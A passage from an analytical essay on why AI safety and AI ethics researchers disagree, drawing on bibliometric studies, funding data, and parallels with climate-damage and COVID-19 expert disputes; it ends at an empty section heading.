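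Of these collaborations, 83.1% stayed within one community. Among those involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations between the communities, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

$$\frac{277 + 214}{277 + 214 + 100} \approx 83.1\%$$

In the coauthorship network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. If the same people had chosen coauthors at random, about 51% would have, because each community makes up roughly half of the network.

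However, the method produces some of the excess. An author's label comes from that author's papers, so two people who write a paper together share part of their label, and two who write all their papers together always have the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling labels at random among authors, but shuffling breaks this link and so can't correct for it. The percentages also have no category for mixed authors, who made up 51% of those with two or more papers. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either assigned them to one side or left them out, and both choices undercount contact between the fields.

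The paper's claim about bridges between the fields is weaker. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of coauthors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 86.4%, because a few prolific authors connect almost any two groups in a network like this. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five coauthor steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

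None of this shows that separation causes disagreement. People choose coauthors who care about the same problems, so different priorities would produce separate networks even if those networks didn't affect anyone's views. Fields can also be separate without disagreeing, as heart surgery and dermatology are. In the eight-week forecasting project, prolonged contact with the other group barely changed anyone's estimates, which is some evidence against isolation as the main cause. But participants presumably kept the same jobs and colleagues, so the project didn't test the effect of changing those too.

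### Papers that ignore the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. The full text was available for 3,536 of them. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it integrated the two fields' concerns.

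| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Integrates both fields' concerns | Number | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | little | little | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | little | yes | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | yes | yes | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Confrontation | yes | little | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the same score if the dispute is irrelevant to its topic. Someone studying how image classifiers cope with noisy data, for example, has little reason to mention it. Specialisation may therefore explain most of the 95.4% of papers that don't engage. The difference in confrontation is more interesting, since 26 ethics papers rejected the other field's framing, compared with only six safety papers.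 Those numbers are small, and the researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements.

The two fields work on many of the same problems. Both want to explain AI decisions, though ethics researchers often want to help a rejected applicant contest the decision, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the system. Both study misleading benchmarks, secrecy about training data, malicious use, weak governance, and systems that fail in conditions their training didn't cover. They overlap most directly in trying to teach AI systems human values. About 31% of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. No bridging papers dealt with resistance to adversarial attacks, but 20% of disengaged papers did.

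Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI safety and AI ethics researchers jointly study how their safeguards interact. For example, some methods of reducing toxic language in AI models also bias the models against marginalised groups. A safety team that never reads ethics research could adopt such a method without knowing that it harms these groups.

### Safety papers overtake ethics papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, the year safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

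Separate venues explain less of the split than one might expect, because about 97% of the safety papers and 66% of the ethics papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. The fields differ more in the evidence they use and in what their abstracts mention.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
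| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

These habits could help sustain different standards of evidence. A researcher who learns to judge work by benchmark scores may find interviews with benefit claimants unconvincing, and may apply the same standard when reviewing other people's papers. But the figures come only from titles and abstracts, and studying how to make a model resist attack requires different evidence from studying who loses benefits.

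Silva and Oduro focus mainly on racism. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Even papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English presented their findings as ethics. Under Silva and Oduro's definitions, most research on social bias counts as ethics, which explains part of this pattern. They therefore recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately and found that only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in safety terms.

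The safety papers also rarely focused on catastrophe. Only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most of the safety papers were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. The study left out preprints and company reports, where much research on catastrophic risk appears, so conference papers are a poor guide to what people who worry about extinction think.

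The definition of safety also affects how wide the divide looks. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% in that category and most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. Some of the separation that Roytburg and Miller measured may therefore be between ethics researchers and engineers who have no particular view about extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider defining AI safety simply as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would include much of AI ethics, but they argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

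### Does worry about extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction argument is about several resources, including public concern, talent, money and policy time. They don't all work the same way, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

The best experiments are about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

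The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such catastrophes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

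This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It can't settle whether present harms lose money or policy time, because participants could rate their worry about one harm higher without lowering it for another. A foundation that moves $2 million of a fixed budget to extinction must take it from something else, and a minister with time for one AI bill must also choose. The participants also read headlines for only a few minutes, and most people don't award grants or draft laws. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that talk of distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

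Publication counts measure researchers' attention more directly. Silva and Oduro found that while safety papers multiplied, ethics papers also rose, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of all accepted papers. At the general conferences, however, ethics' share fell to 4.2%. Ethics research grew, but it might have grown faster if safety had attracted fewer people.

### Where the money goes

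Funding for AI safety has risen quickly. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The expected 2026 giving of all the funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) totals about $1.85 billion, although the bulletin counts some money twice and many of its figures are estimates.

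The nearest comparison for present harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI* describes the first grants, which support public education about AI, journalism, policy research and community involvement in setting standards.

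There appears to be no complete account of funding for either safety or ethics. Humanity AI's total leaves out government grants, university posts, company teams and other foundation funding for ethics research, and some of its own money will go to education and the arts. The total therefore doesn't show that safety gets 18 times as much money as ethics.

Even a reliable ratio wouldn't show whether safety took money from ethics, because that depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. AI safety is one of a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. If it spent less on AI safety, the money might go to preventing malaria, which it also funds, rather than to research on biased algorithms. The distraction argument is stronger for a university department or government agency with a fixed AI budget, because the two fields compete directly for that money.

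Funding can also keep the communities apart by affecting careers. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers new AI safety organisations between $200,000 and more than $200 million, and automatically rejects applications unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A researcher who studies wrongful benefit cuts would have to connect that work to catastrophic risks to qualify. This gives researchers a strong incentive to change how they describe their work, and perhaps eventually what they believe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that money and politics may be the main causes of open confrontation, but they did not study funding.

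### Working together without agreeing

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two communities rely on "incompletely theorized agreements", an idea from constitutional law in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Such agreements suit cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement won't be resolved soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. For AI, they suggest cooperating on military uses, disinformation, the release of research that others could misuse, and protection from opaque systems that influence people's behaviour. A researcher worried about surveillance today and one worried about a permanent future dictatorship could both support limits on such systems.

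Stix and Maas attribute the split partly to values and evidence standards, but they think the most important factor may be a practical disagreement about whether present problems have lasting effects and whether policies written now will still matter when AI is much more advanced. They propose an agreement that people can sign whatever their reasons, so the proposal doesn't depend on this diagnosis, though it does assume that a divided community has less influence on governments. They support that assumption with a few historical cases, including one in which scientists' unity on concrete goals helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

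They also admit that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, or be too vague to have any effect. For instance, both communities might support a new inspection agency, then disagree again over how many of its 100 inspectors should check benefits software and how many should check advanced models for dangerous abilities.

Sætra and Danaher want the two sides to address that disagreement directly, using methods companies already use to manage risk. They compare AI policy to a chemical company that must prevent spills this year while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business. For each risk, the company can tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Each response should be proportionate to the risk and consistent with the others. Similarly, a government might reduce bias now while taking smaller precautions against extinction.

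This approach assumes that the dispute is mostly about the probability and size of harms. It would help with Expert B, who differs from Expert A only in thinking catastrophe less likely, because a risk matrix would show that difference. It would help less with Expert E, who gives extra weight to harm to poor families, because a matrix has no separate entry for what society owes them.

Roytburg and Miller assume that separation is a large part of the problem. They recommend joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and tests that check whether a model both resists misuse and treats groups fairly. Joint projects could also show whether separation affects researchers' priorities. Organisers could randomly assign willing researchers to mixed or single-field projects lasting a year or more, and ask them to rank AI harms before and after. If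 the rankings converged more in the mixed projects, separation would be one cause of the disagreement; if not, it would need another explanation.

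## How climate experts have split over distant harm

Economists and natural scientists have been estimating the damage from global warming for more than thirty years. Like AI ethics and AI safety researchers, they have mostly worked in separate fields. Although they had much of the same evidence, they disagreed, sometimes enormously, about how bad the damage would be. This section's evidence comes from experts, but none of them were asked about AI.

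### Nineteen experts, one set of temperatures

Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 experts about how far global warming would reduce the world's economic output. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, reproduce the answers and severely criticise how Nordhaus used them. The panel, which included Nordhaus himself, consisted of ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers, of whom three specialised in climate.

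The experts all considered the same three scenarios, so they couldn't disagree about how much warming there would be or when. Eighteen of them gave a best guess of the loss and a high estimate, which they thought it had only a 10% chance of exceeding.

| Scenario | Median best guess | Average best guess | Range of best guesses | Range of high estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C by 2090 | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0 to 21% | 0.5 to 31% |
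| 6°C by 2175 | 4.7% | 6.1% | 0 to 35% | 1.5 to 50% |
| 6°C by 2090 | 5.5% | 10.4% | 0.8 to 62% | 3 to 100% |

The figures are losses of world output. In the last scenario, one person gave a 10% chance that the world economy would be wiped out, while another gave a 10% chance of a loss greater than 3%.

Much of this variation was between disciplines. The eight economists who worked mainly outside environmental economics expected about a thirtieth as much damage as the natural scientists did. With so few people in each group, a different panel could easily have produced a tenfold or hundredfold gap. The gap is hard to attribute to distance in time, since 2090 was equally far away for everyone. In the model of how experts weigh a harm, these experts disagreed about the harm's size, $s$.

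### Indoor economies and tipping points

Nordhaus expected climate change to do little damage because most of a modern economy operates indoors. In 1991 he estimated that 87% of American output came from sectors that it would hardly affect, including manufacturing, trade, finance and government. Keen and colleagues reply that he confused climate with weather. A roof protects a factory from rain, but the factory still needs power, materials, and workers who can survive in the surrounding town.

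Economic growth also makes the losses look small. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, the rate Nordhaus used as an illustration, people will be about 4.4 times as rich in a century. A 3.6% loss would leave them 4.3 times as rich, and even a 21% loss, the highest best guess for 3°C of warming, would leave them 3.5 times as rich. One respondent thought it would take "a very sharp pencil" to see the difference warming made.

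The split is partly a matter of framing. The climate scientists Sherwood and Huber pointed out that economists typically put the damage from 10°C of warming at 10% to 30% of world output, which is like returning output to its level about two decades earlier. The same warming would probably make nearly half of the world's habitable land uninhabitable. Someone who thinks about land will find it much more alarming than someone who thinks about output.

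Values also contributed to the disagreement. One economist said, "I don't care about ants except for drugs", meaning that a species mattered only if people could use it. Another respondent warned that losing genetic variety could make tropical countries poorer. The economist could accept that forecast without coming to value species for their own sake.

The scientist who refused to give numbers thought the evidence was too weak to support them. He was amazed that economists would estimate economic loss from a single global temperature, which is a poor summary of the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor object to probabilities of AI extinction for similar reasons. But they use the objection to argue against alarm about AI, whereas this scientist came from the discipline that was more worried about warming.

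The clearest disagreement over forecasts was about tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate changes abruptly or irreversibly. In 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues warned that several could be crossed this century, and that 2°C of warming or less might be enough to push Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet past theirs. Nordhaus left sharp thresholds out of his economic model, citing their paper as finding no critical tipping point with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached 3°C. But 300 years was how long Greenland's ice would take to melt after crossing the threshold, as a critique co-written by Lenton pointed out. Lenton was defending his own work, but the passages the critique quotes support him. Adding tipping points to Nordhaus's model raised its estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide more than eightfold.

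Nordhaus did take catastrophe into account. In an earlier version of the model, he gave a 0.6% chance that the Atlantic's main system of currents would collapse if the world warmed by 3°C by 2090, and thought a collapse could cost 25% to 30% of output. Weighted by that probability, the loss is less than 0.2% of output. Because he assumed that people strongly dislike large risks, he calculated that avoiding this one was worth 1% of output, about half of all the damage he expected at 3°C. His critics mainly thought his probabilities were too low.

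### Higher estimates and a smaller gap

Later surveys of economists produced higher estimates. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. On average, the 365 respondents expected 3°C of warming by 2090, the first of Nordhaus's scenarios, to cost about 10% of output, compared with 3.6% in the 1994 survey.

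Howard and Sylvan's larger survey for the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) drew responses from 738 of the 2,169 economists they invited. *74% of economists favor drastic action on climate* (Hiar, 2021) reports that the median respondent expected 3°C of warming by 2075 to cost 5% of output a year, about as much as the pandemic was expected to cost the world in 2020. That is well above the 1994 median of 1.9%, but it can't be compared with the 2015 average, which a few very high answers could have raised. PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* describes economists as increasingly alarmed, even compared with five years earlier.

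These surveys left out climate scientists, so they can't measure the gap between the disciplines. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, surveyed both. In 2016 he emailed 6,833 authors of highly cited climate research, asking how likely various economic losses were and how far emissions would have to fall to avoid a loss of 20% or more. From their answers he calculated a social cost of carbon, the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide:

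$$\text{social cost of carbon} = \frac{\text{present value of the output saved by avoiding extreme losses}}{\text{tons of emissions cut to avoid them}}$$

He did this by calculating a figure for each person and averaging the figures, and also by fitting a single probability curve to all the answers from each discipline.

| | Economists | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely loss of output in 2066 | 8.6% | 12.1% |
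| Most likely loss of output in 2150 | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Average discount rate | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Social cost of carbon, average of individual figures | $174 | $316 |
| Social cost of carbon, curve with few extreme losses | $149 | $200 |
| Social cost of carbon, curve with more extreme losses | $348 | $270 |

The climate scientists expected 1.4 times as much damage in 2066 as the economists, but only 1.1 times as much in 2150. The concerned and sceptical AI forecasters also came closer together over longer periods. Discounting doesn't explain the difference, because the climate scientists discounted the future slightly more, and Pindyck used a 3% rate for everyone when he calculated the individual figures.

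The social cost of carbon is a less reliable guide to the gap between climate scientists and economists. In Robert Pindyck's survey, the climate scientists' figure was nearly twice the economists' when he averaged across individuals, but lower when he used a curve with more extreme losses. Only about 9% of the people he contacted gave usable answers, and he acknowledges that those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

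Respondents who were fairly sure of their probabilities expected about the same most likely losses as everyone else but thought extreme losses less likely, which roughly halved their social cost of carbon. So experts who agree about the most likely outcome can still disagree about how likely a disaster is.

The gap was about thirtyfold in 1994 and less than twofold for the most likely loss in 2016, but that may not be because the damage became more visible. The two surveys asked different kinds of economists. Pindyck's economists had published influential research on climate change, while most of Nordhaus's worked mainly on other subjects. A 1994 survey that put Pindyck's questions to economists who specialized in climate change might also have found a small gap.

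Better data, as well as visible damage, may have changed some minds. One later study used temperature and output records from 1960 to 2010 to project a 23% loss of output by 2100. An economist could have raised a damage estimate after reading it without feeling that climate change was any closer. Nordhaus's estimate fell, however. His 2008 formula implies a loss of about 2.5% at 3°C of warming, and his 2018 formula implies about 2.0%.

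### Erring on the side of least drama

Climate scientists themselves may have underestimated the danger. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that these scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they require more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

If that's right, they ask for stronger evidence as the possible loss grows, whereas the rule for inductive risk would accept weaker evidence. Their standard is poorly suited to deciding whether to warn people about a flood, though it may be a sensible way to protect a theory from passing fashions.

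Their main evidence is a comparison of old projections with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. But temperatures stayed within the projected range, and the IPCC's first report had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

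### The ice missing from the 2007 projection

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. This included the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces. But ice sheets also lose ice by sliding into the ocean, and this flow can speed up. Meltwater lubricates the base of the ice, and when the floating shelves at its edge break up, the ice behind them meets less resistance. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were already changing much faster than models had projected. If the whole sheet disintegrated, it would raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia.

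Brysse and colleagues describe four ways the report could have handled this. It could have used the flawed models with a warning, made rough estimates by simpler methods, or presented its range as a probable minimum. It took the fourth option, which was to assume that the flow would stay roughly constant and state in the text that any rapid change had been left out. Within a few years, some scientists were publishing estimates as high as two metres.

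Several of the authors said in interviews that this was the best judgement they could make with the information they had. The glaciologist Richard Alley said they "don't know enough to give an answer". If they had published a guess, critics could have accused them of making up a number. But because they left out the most uncertain part, readers could easily mistake their range for a complete estimate. In the terms Lohn uses for AI risk, the range was closer to Belief than to Plausibility.

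James Hansen, then a NASA climate scientist, was among the strongest critics of scientists' reticence in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007). He recalled a court case in which a lawyer for car manufacturers asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. He couldn't, although glaciologists had told him privately that they were deeply concerned. He suspected that they had learned from what happened to John Mercer, who warned in 1978 that West Antarctica's ice might disintegrate. Scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed to gain more authority, and Hansen believed that cautious researchers also found it easier to get funding.

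Hansen's own illustration assumed that ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to the sea between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade. After nine decades the total would be

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 256 = 2^9 - 1 = 511 \text{ cm}$$

or about 5 metres. If it doubled every 20 years instead, the total would be only about half a metre. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove his choice of ten years. The contribution from ice sheets had at least doubled in the previous decade, but one doubling says little about the next eight. He relied on the physics of the ice and on much faster sea-level rise in the distant past. A scientist who accepted only measured trends could reasonably have reached a different answer from the same data.

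### Crying wolf

A comment on RealClimate (2008), a blog run by climate scientists, objected to presenting a hypothesis like Hansen's as an established theory before anyone had properly tested it. Resilience's *Hansen still argues 5m 21st C sea level rise possible* reports that most papers written in response projected more sea-level rise than the IPCC had in 2001, but less than Hansen feared. Those papers partly support both Hansen's criticism of the IPCC and the criticism of him.

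Caution can also protect scientists' credibility. In February 1992 NASA warned that a severe ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. NASA then resolved not to issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that if scientists cry wolf too often, nobody will believe them. He also suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes were worse than those in IPCC reports.

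Brysse and colleagues ask what credibility is for if scientists don't use it to warn people of real dangers. The question is fair, but scientists also need credibility for people to believe their warnings. Even Hansen thought the IPCC's caution helped make its conclusions authoritative, and he wanted scientists to give blunter warnings elsewhere.

Other scientists doubt that underestimation is a general pattern. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, says that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. The evidence for least drama is also weaker than it looks, because the reviews that Brysse's team cites use overlapping data, cover short periods and repeatedly examine ice and sea level, which are closely connected. Models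 that simulate ice badly would produce the same errors even if the scientists who built them had no fear of drama.

Shanklin's remark is more direct evidence of reticence because it concerns a difference between what scientists believe and what they publish. Hansen gives another example from a 1989 conference, where participants said that most of them would acknowledge greenhouse warming in a secret ballot, though they were reluctant to say so publicly. Researchers could look for reticence among AI experts by comparing their anonymous forecasts with their public statements.

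### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Climate scientists can test much of what they believe. Hansen lists records of past climates, measurements of the atmosphere, and simulations checked against observations. Satellites had shown that Greenland and Antarctica were each losing about 150 cubic kilometres of ice a year. AI researchers can measure what current systems do and how fast they are improving, but they have no tested theory for estimating the probability of human extinction from those measurements.

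Some climate projections are more reliable than others, though. Oreskes (2010), in *Adaptation to Global Warming*, notes that models broadly agree about average global temperature but differ widely on regional rainfall. Estimates of economic damage are even less reliable, because they also depend on how societies respond. Economists and natural scientists disagreed most about this damage, so the comparison with AI fits the damage from warming better than warming itself.

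Climate scientists could also check the IPCC's sea-level projections within a few years and correct them, but nobody would be alive to correct a forecast that wrongly ruled out human extinction.

The surveys were also narrower than the dispute among AI researchers. Nordhaus and Pindyck asked how large the damage would be, but not whether preventing it should come before helping people who are already suffering. An economist and a climate scientist could have given the same estimate and still disagreed about which should come first.

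Climate scientists' underestimates of sea-level rise don't show that experts are also underestimating the danger from AI. Hansen thought that climate scientists lost funding and respect when they made alarming claims. In AI safety, social pressure may push estimates up instead, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a high estimate signals commitment.

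## How pandemic experts split before and after the harm arrived

Global warming has come closer over decades, but COVID-19 did so within weeks. In January 2020, British and American experts were reading about an outbreak in one Chinese city. By April, the disease was filling hospitals where they lived and killing people like them, and it was no longer hypothetical. The experts were mostly the same people throughout, so if psychological distance had caused their disagreements, they should have agreed more as it shrank.

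The evidence on this comes from experts, mainly those who argued in public or answered surveys, and none of it concerns AI.

### Two epidemiologists in March 2020

On 17 March 2020, when the United States had recorded about 70 deaths, the health news site STAT published *A fiasco in the making?* (Ioannidis, 2020). John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist and statistician at Stanford, warned that governments were making major decisions without reliable data. Testing was so limited, he wrote, that the true number of infections could be three times the number detected, or 300 times. Doctors had completely tested only one closed population, the people aboard a cruise ship, where seven of 700 infected people died. After adjusting for the passengers' age, he thought the fatality rate among infected Americans might be anywhere from 0.05% to 1%. If the rate was at the low end, he wrote, locking down the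 world "may be totally irrational".

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replied in STAT the next day with *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19* (Lipsitch, 2020). He agreed that the data were poor but argued that this was no reason to wait. Nobody knew how many people had caught the virus or what share of them would become severely ill. But the number of severe cases is the product of the two, and that number was visible in Wuhan and northern Italy. If ten times as many people had caught the virus as doctors thought, each infection would be a tenth as dangerous, but hospitals would have the same number of severely ill patients.

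Much of the difference between their two pictures was about how far the virus would spread:

$$\text{deaths} = \text{population} \times \text{share infected} \times \text{fatality rate}$$

Ioannidis gave an example in which 1% of about 330 million Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, or about 10,000 people. Lipsitch expected the virus to keep spreading until nearly half the population was immune, because each infected person was infecting about two others. If half the population were infected, the same fatality rate would mean about 495,000 deaths. Even Ioannidis's lowest fatality rate would mean 82,500, more than the 22,000 to 55,000 flu deaths he cited for that winter.

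Critics treated Ioannidis's figure of 10,000 deaths as a forecast. *The Ioannidis Affair*, an opinion piece that Scientific American published and later corrected, defends it as the low end of a range that reached the level of the 1918 flu pandemic. Ioannidis gave both ends of that range, but also wrote that he did not "espouse" the worst case.

Another of Lipsitch's reasons for acting early was that people need intensive care about three weeks after they catch the virus. If new cases double every five days, they double about four times in those three weeks. By the time a ward fills, roughly 16 times as many people are catching the virus as when its patients caught it. Lipsitch told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that people should worry about "the situation four weeks from now", which he said was hard for them to grasp. He pointed to Guangzhou, which took precautions early in its epidemic and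 at its peak needed a hundredth as many intensive-care beds as Wuhan.

That remark sounds like a distance explanation, and it may well explain why the public was slow to react, but it doesn't fit Ioannidis, who was also worried about the future. He feared that long lockdowns could lead to financial crisis, civil strife and even war, with "billions, not just millions" of lives at stake. An expert who neglected remote harms would have ignored these, since they were further off than full hospitals and there was even less evidence for them.

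### Fuller's two traditions

In *Models v. Evidence*, a May 2020 essay in the Boston Review, the physician and philosopher of medicine Jonathan Fuller, of the University of Pittsburgh, traced such disagreements to two traditions. He described public health epidemiologists as pragmatic, because they track outbreaks with whatever is available, including simulations, theory and observations of past epidemics. Clinical epidemiologists, who usually advise doctors on treatments, care most about the quality of evidence. They prefer randomised trials and are slower to recommend action.

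Undark's *Are Evidence-Based Medicine and Public Health Incompatible?* (2024) recounts a founding story for each tradition. In 1854 the physician John Snow mapped cholera deaths in London and saw that they clustered around one water pump. That observation was enough for him to infer, correctly, that the disease spread through water. Someone trained on this story will tend to fear waiting too long. Clinical epidemiologists are closer to evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s, and its stories are about observations that misled. Doctors had noticed that women who took hormones after the menopause seemed to have less heart disease, and millions of women received the pills before trials showed that they could raise the risk of heart attacks in some. People who learn from cases like this will tend to worry about treating patients too soon.

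Fuller mentions a review of COVID-19 studies that rated the evidence for quarantine and similar measures "low" to "very low" in quality but still supported using them. So two people can rate the evidence the same way and disagree about whether to act on it.

Lipsitch made much the same point in his reply, which the Boston Review published on 12 May. He thought the two camps differed less about evidence than about action. It makes sense to wait for a trial before prescribing a drug to prevent heart attacks, but an epidemic keeps growing while researchers recruit patients. He also objected to being asked to compromise, since one side already accepted many kinds of evidence and the other insisted on a few.

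Ioannidis answered two weeks later with *The Totality of the Evidence* (2020), which focused on the harm restrictions were doing. His list of harms, reproduced in Carrigan's *The case against lockdown* (2021), includes delayed cancer treatment, 36.5 million more unemployed Americans, and a projected 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis by 2025. The tuberculosis figure came from a model, and Ioannidis had criticised COVID-19 models. He said he hoped this one would prove as wrong as several of those had, but he still thought policymakers should consider it. Lipsitch could have said the same about forecasts of full hospitals. Each was willing to act on uncertain projections of the harm he was more worried about, which is hard to explain by a preference for one type of evidence.

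In a final response, Fuller said that values inevitably play a role when people turn scientific findings into policy.

### Masks, and what counts as proof

Experts in evidence-based medicine disagreed about masks. Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford physician who wrote a popular textbook on the subject, and her colleagues argued in the BMJ in April 2020 that the public should wear masks as a precaution. Trials hadn't shown that this would work, but masks were cheap and might save many lives. Critics including Graham Martin replied that masks could also do harm, perhaps by making people careless, and that precaution might equally be a reason not to impose an untested measure.

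People disagreed about masks partly because they used "masks work" to mean two things. According to Undark, there was good reason to think masks could slow the virus, but the evidence that mask policies would curb a pandemic was inconclusive. A policy can fail even if masks slow the virus, because people may wear them badly or take them off at dinner.

Trials didn't settle the dispute over masks. In a Danish trial that about 4,900 people completed in 2020, 1.8% of those advised to wear masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others. The result was compatible with effects ranging from a 46% reduction in risk to a 23% increase, and the trial measured only whether masks protected the wearer. In a much larger trial in Bangladesh, a campaign raised mask use from 13% to 42% of villagers and cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. Sceptics can call that reduction disappointing,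 while supporters can point out that only 29 in every 100 people had changed their behaviour, so universal use would prevent about 30% of infections if the benefit grows in proportion.

Cochrane, which produces influential reviews of medical evidence, later raised doubts about masks in a review that included only randomised trials. Many critics argued in Undark that those trials were poor or unsuited to the question. Greenhalgh and four colleagues had argued in 2022 that such methods suit "simple, focused questions in a stable context", not a new virus spreading through a whole society. Clinical epidemiologists had a fair complaint too. Paul Glasziou, a leading figure in evidence-based medicine, praised officials for making hard decisions under pressure but thought they then did too little research to find out whether their measures worked.

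### Whether the virus travelled through the air

The two sides came closest to disagreeing about evidence alone on the narrower question of airborne transmission. In March 2020, the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. It thought the virus spread mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground. If so, keeping a metre or two apart would help more than opening windows.

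A year later, Carl Heneghan, the director of Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, reviewed the research with colleagues. They concluded that they couldn't say anything firm about airborne spread, because studies had failed to grow virus from air samples. Greenhalgh and others answered in The Lancet with ten reasons to think the virus was airborne. For example, people in quarantine hotels had caught it from guests in neighbouring rooms whom they never met, and caged animals had caught it from others connected to them only by an air duct. Greenhalgh's group also pointed out that nobody had ever grown measles or tuberculosis from room air, though doctors agree that both are airborne.

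That is a strong objection to requiring one kind of proof. The World Health Organization accepted in 2021 that the virus could spread through the air, including over longer distances indoors, so evidence did change an official position. But Greenhalgh and Heneghan worked at the same university during the same epidemic, and neither was obviously further from the harm.

### Forecasts made in the middle of it

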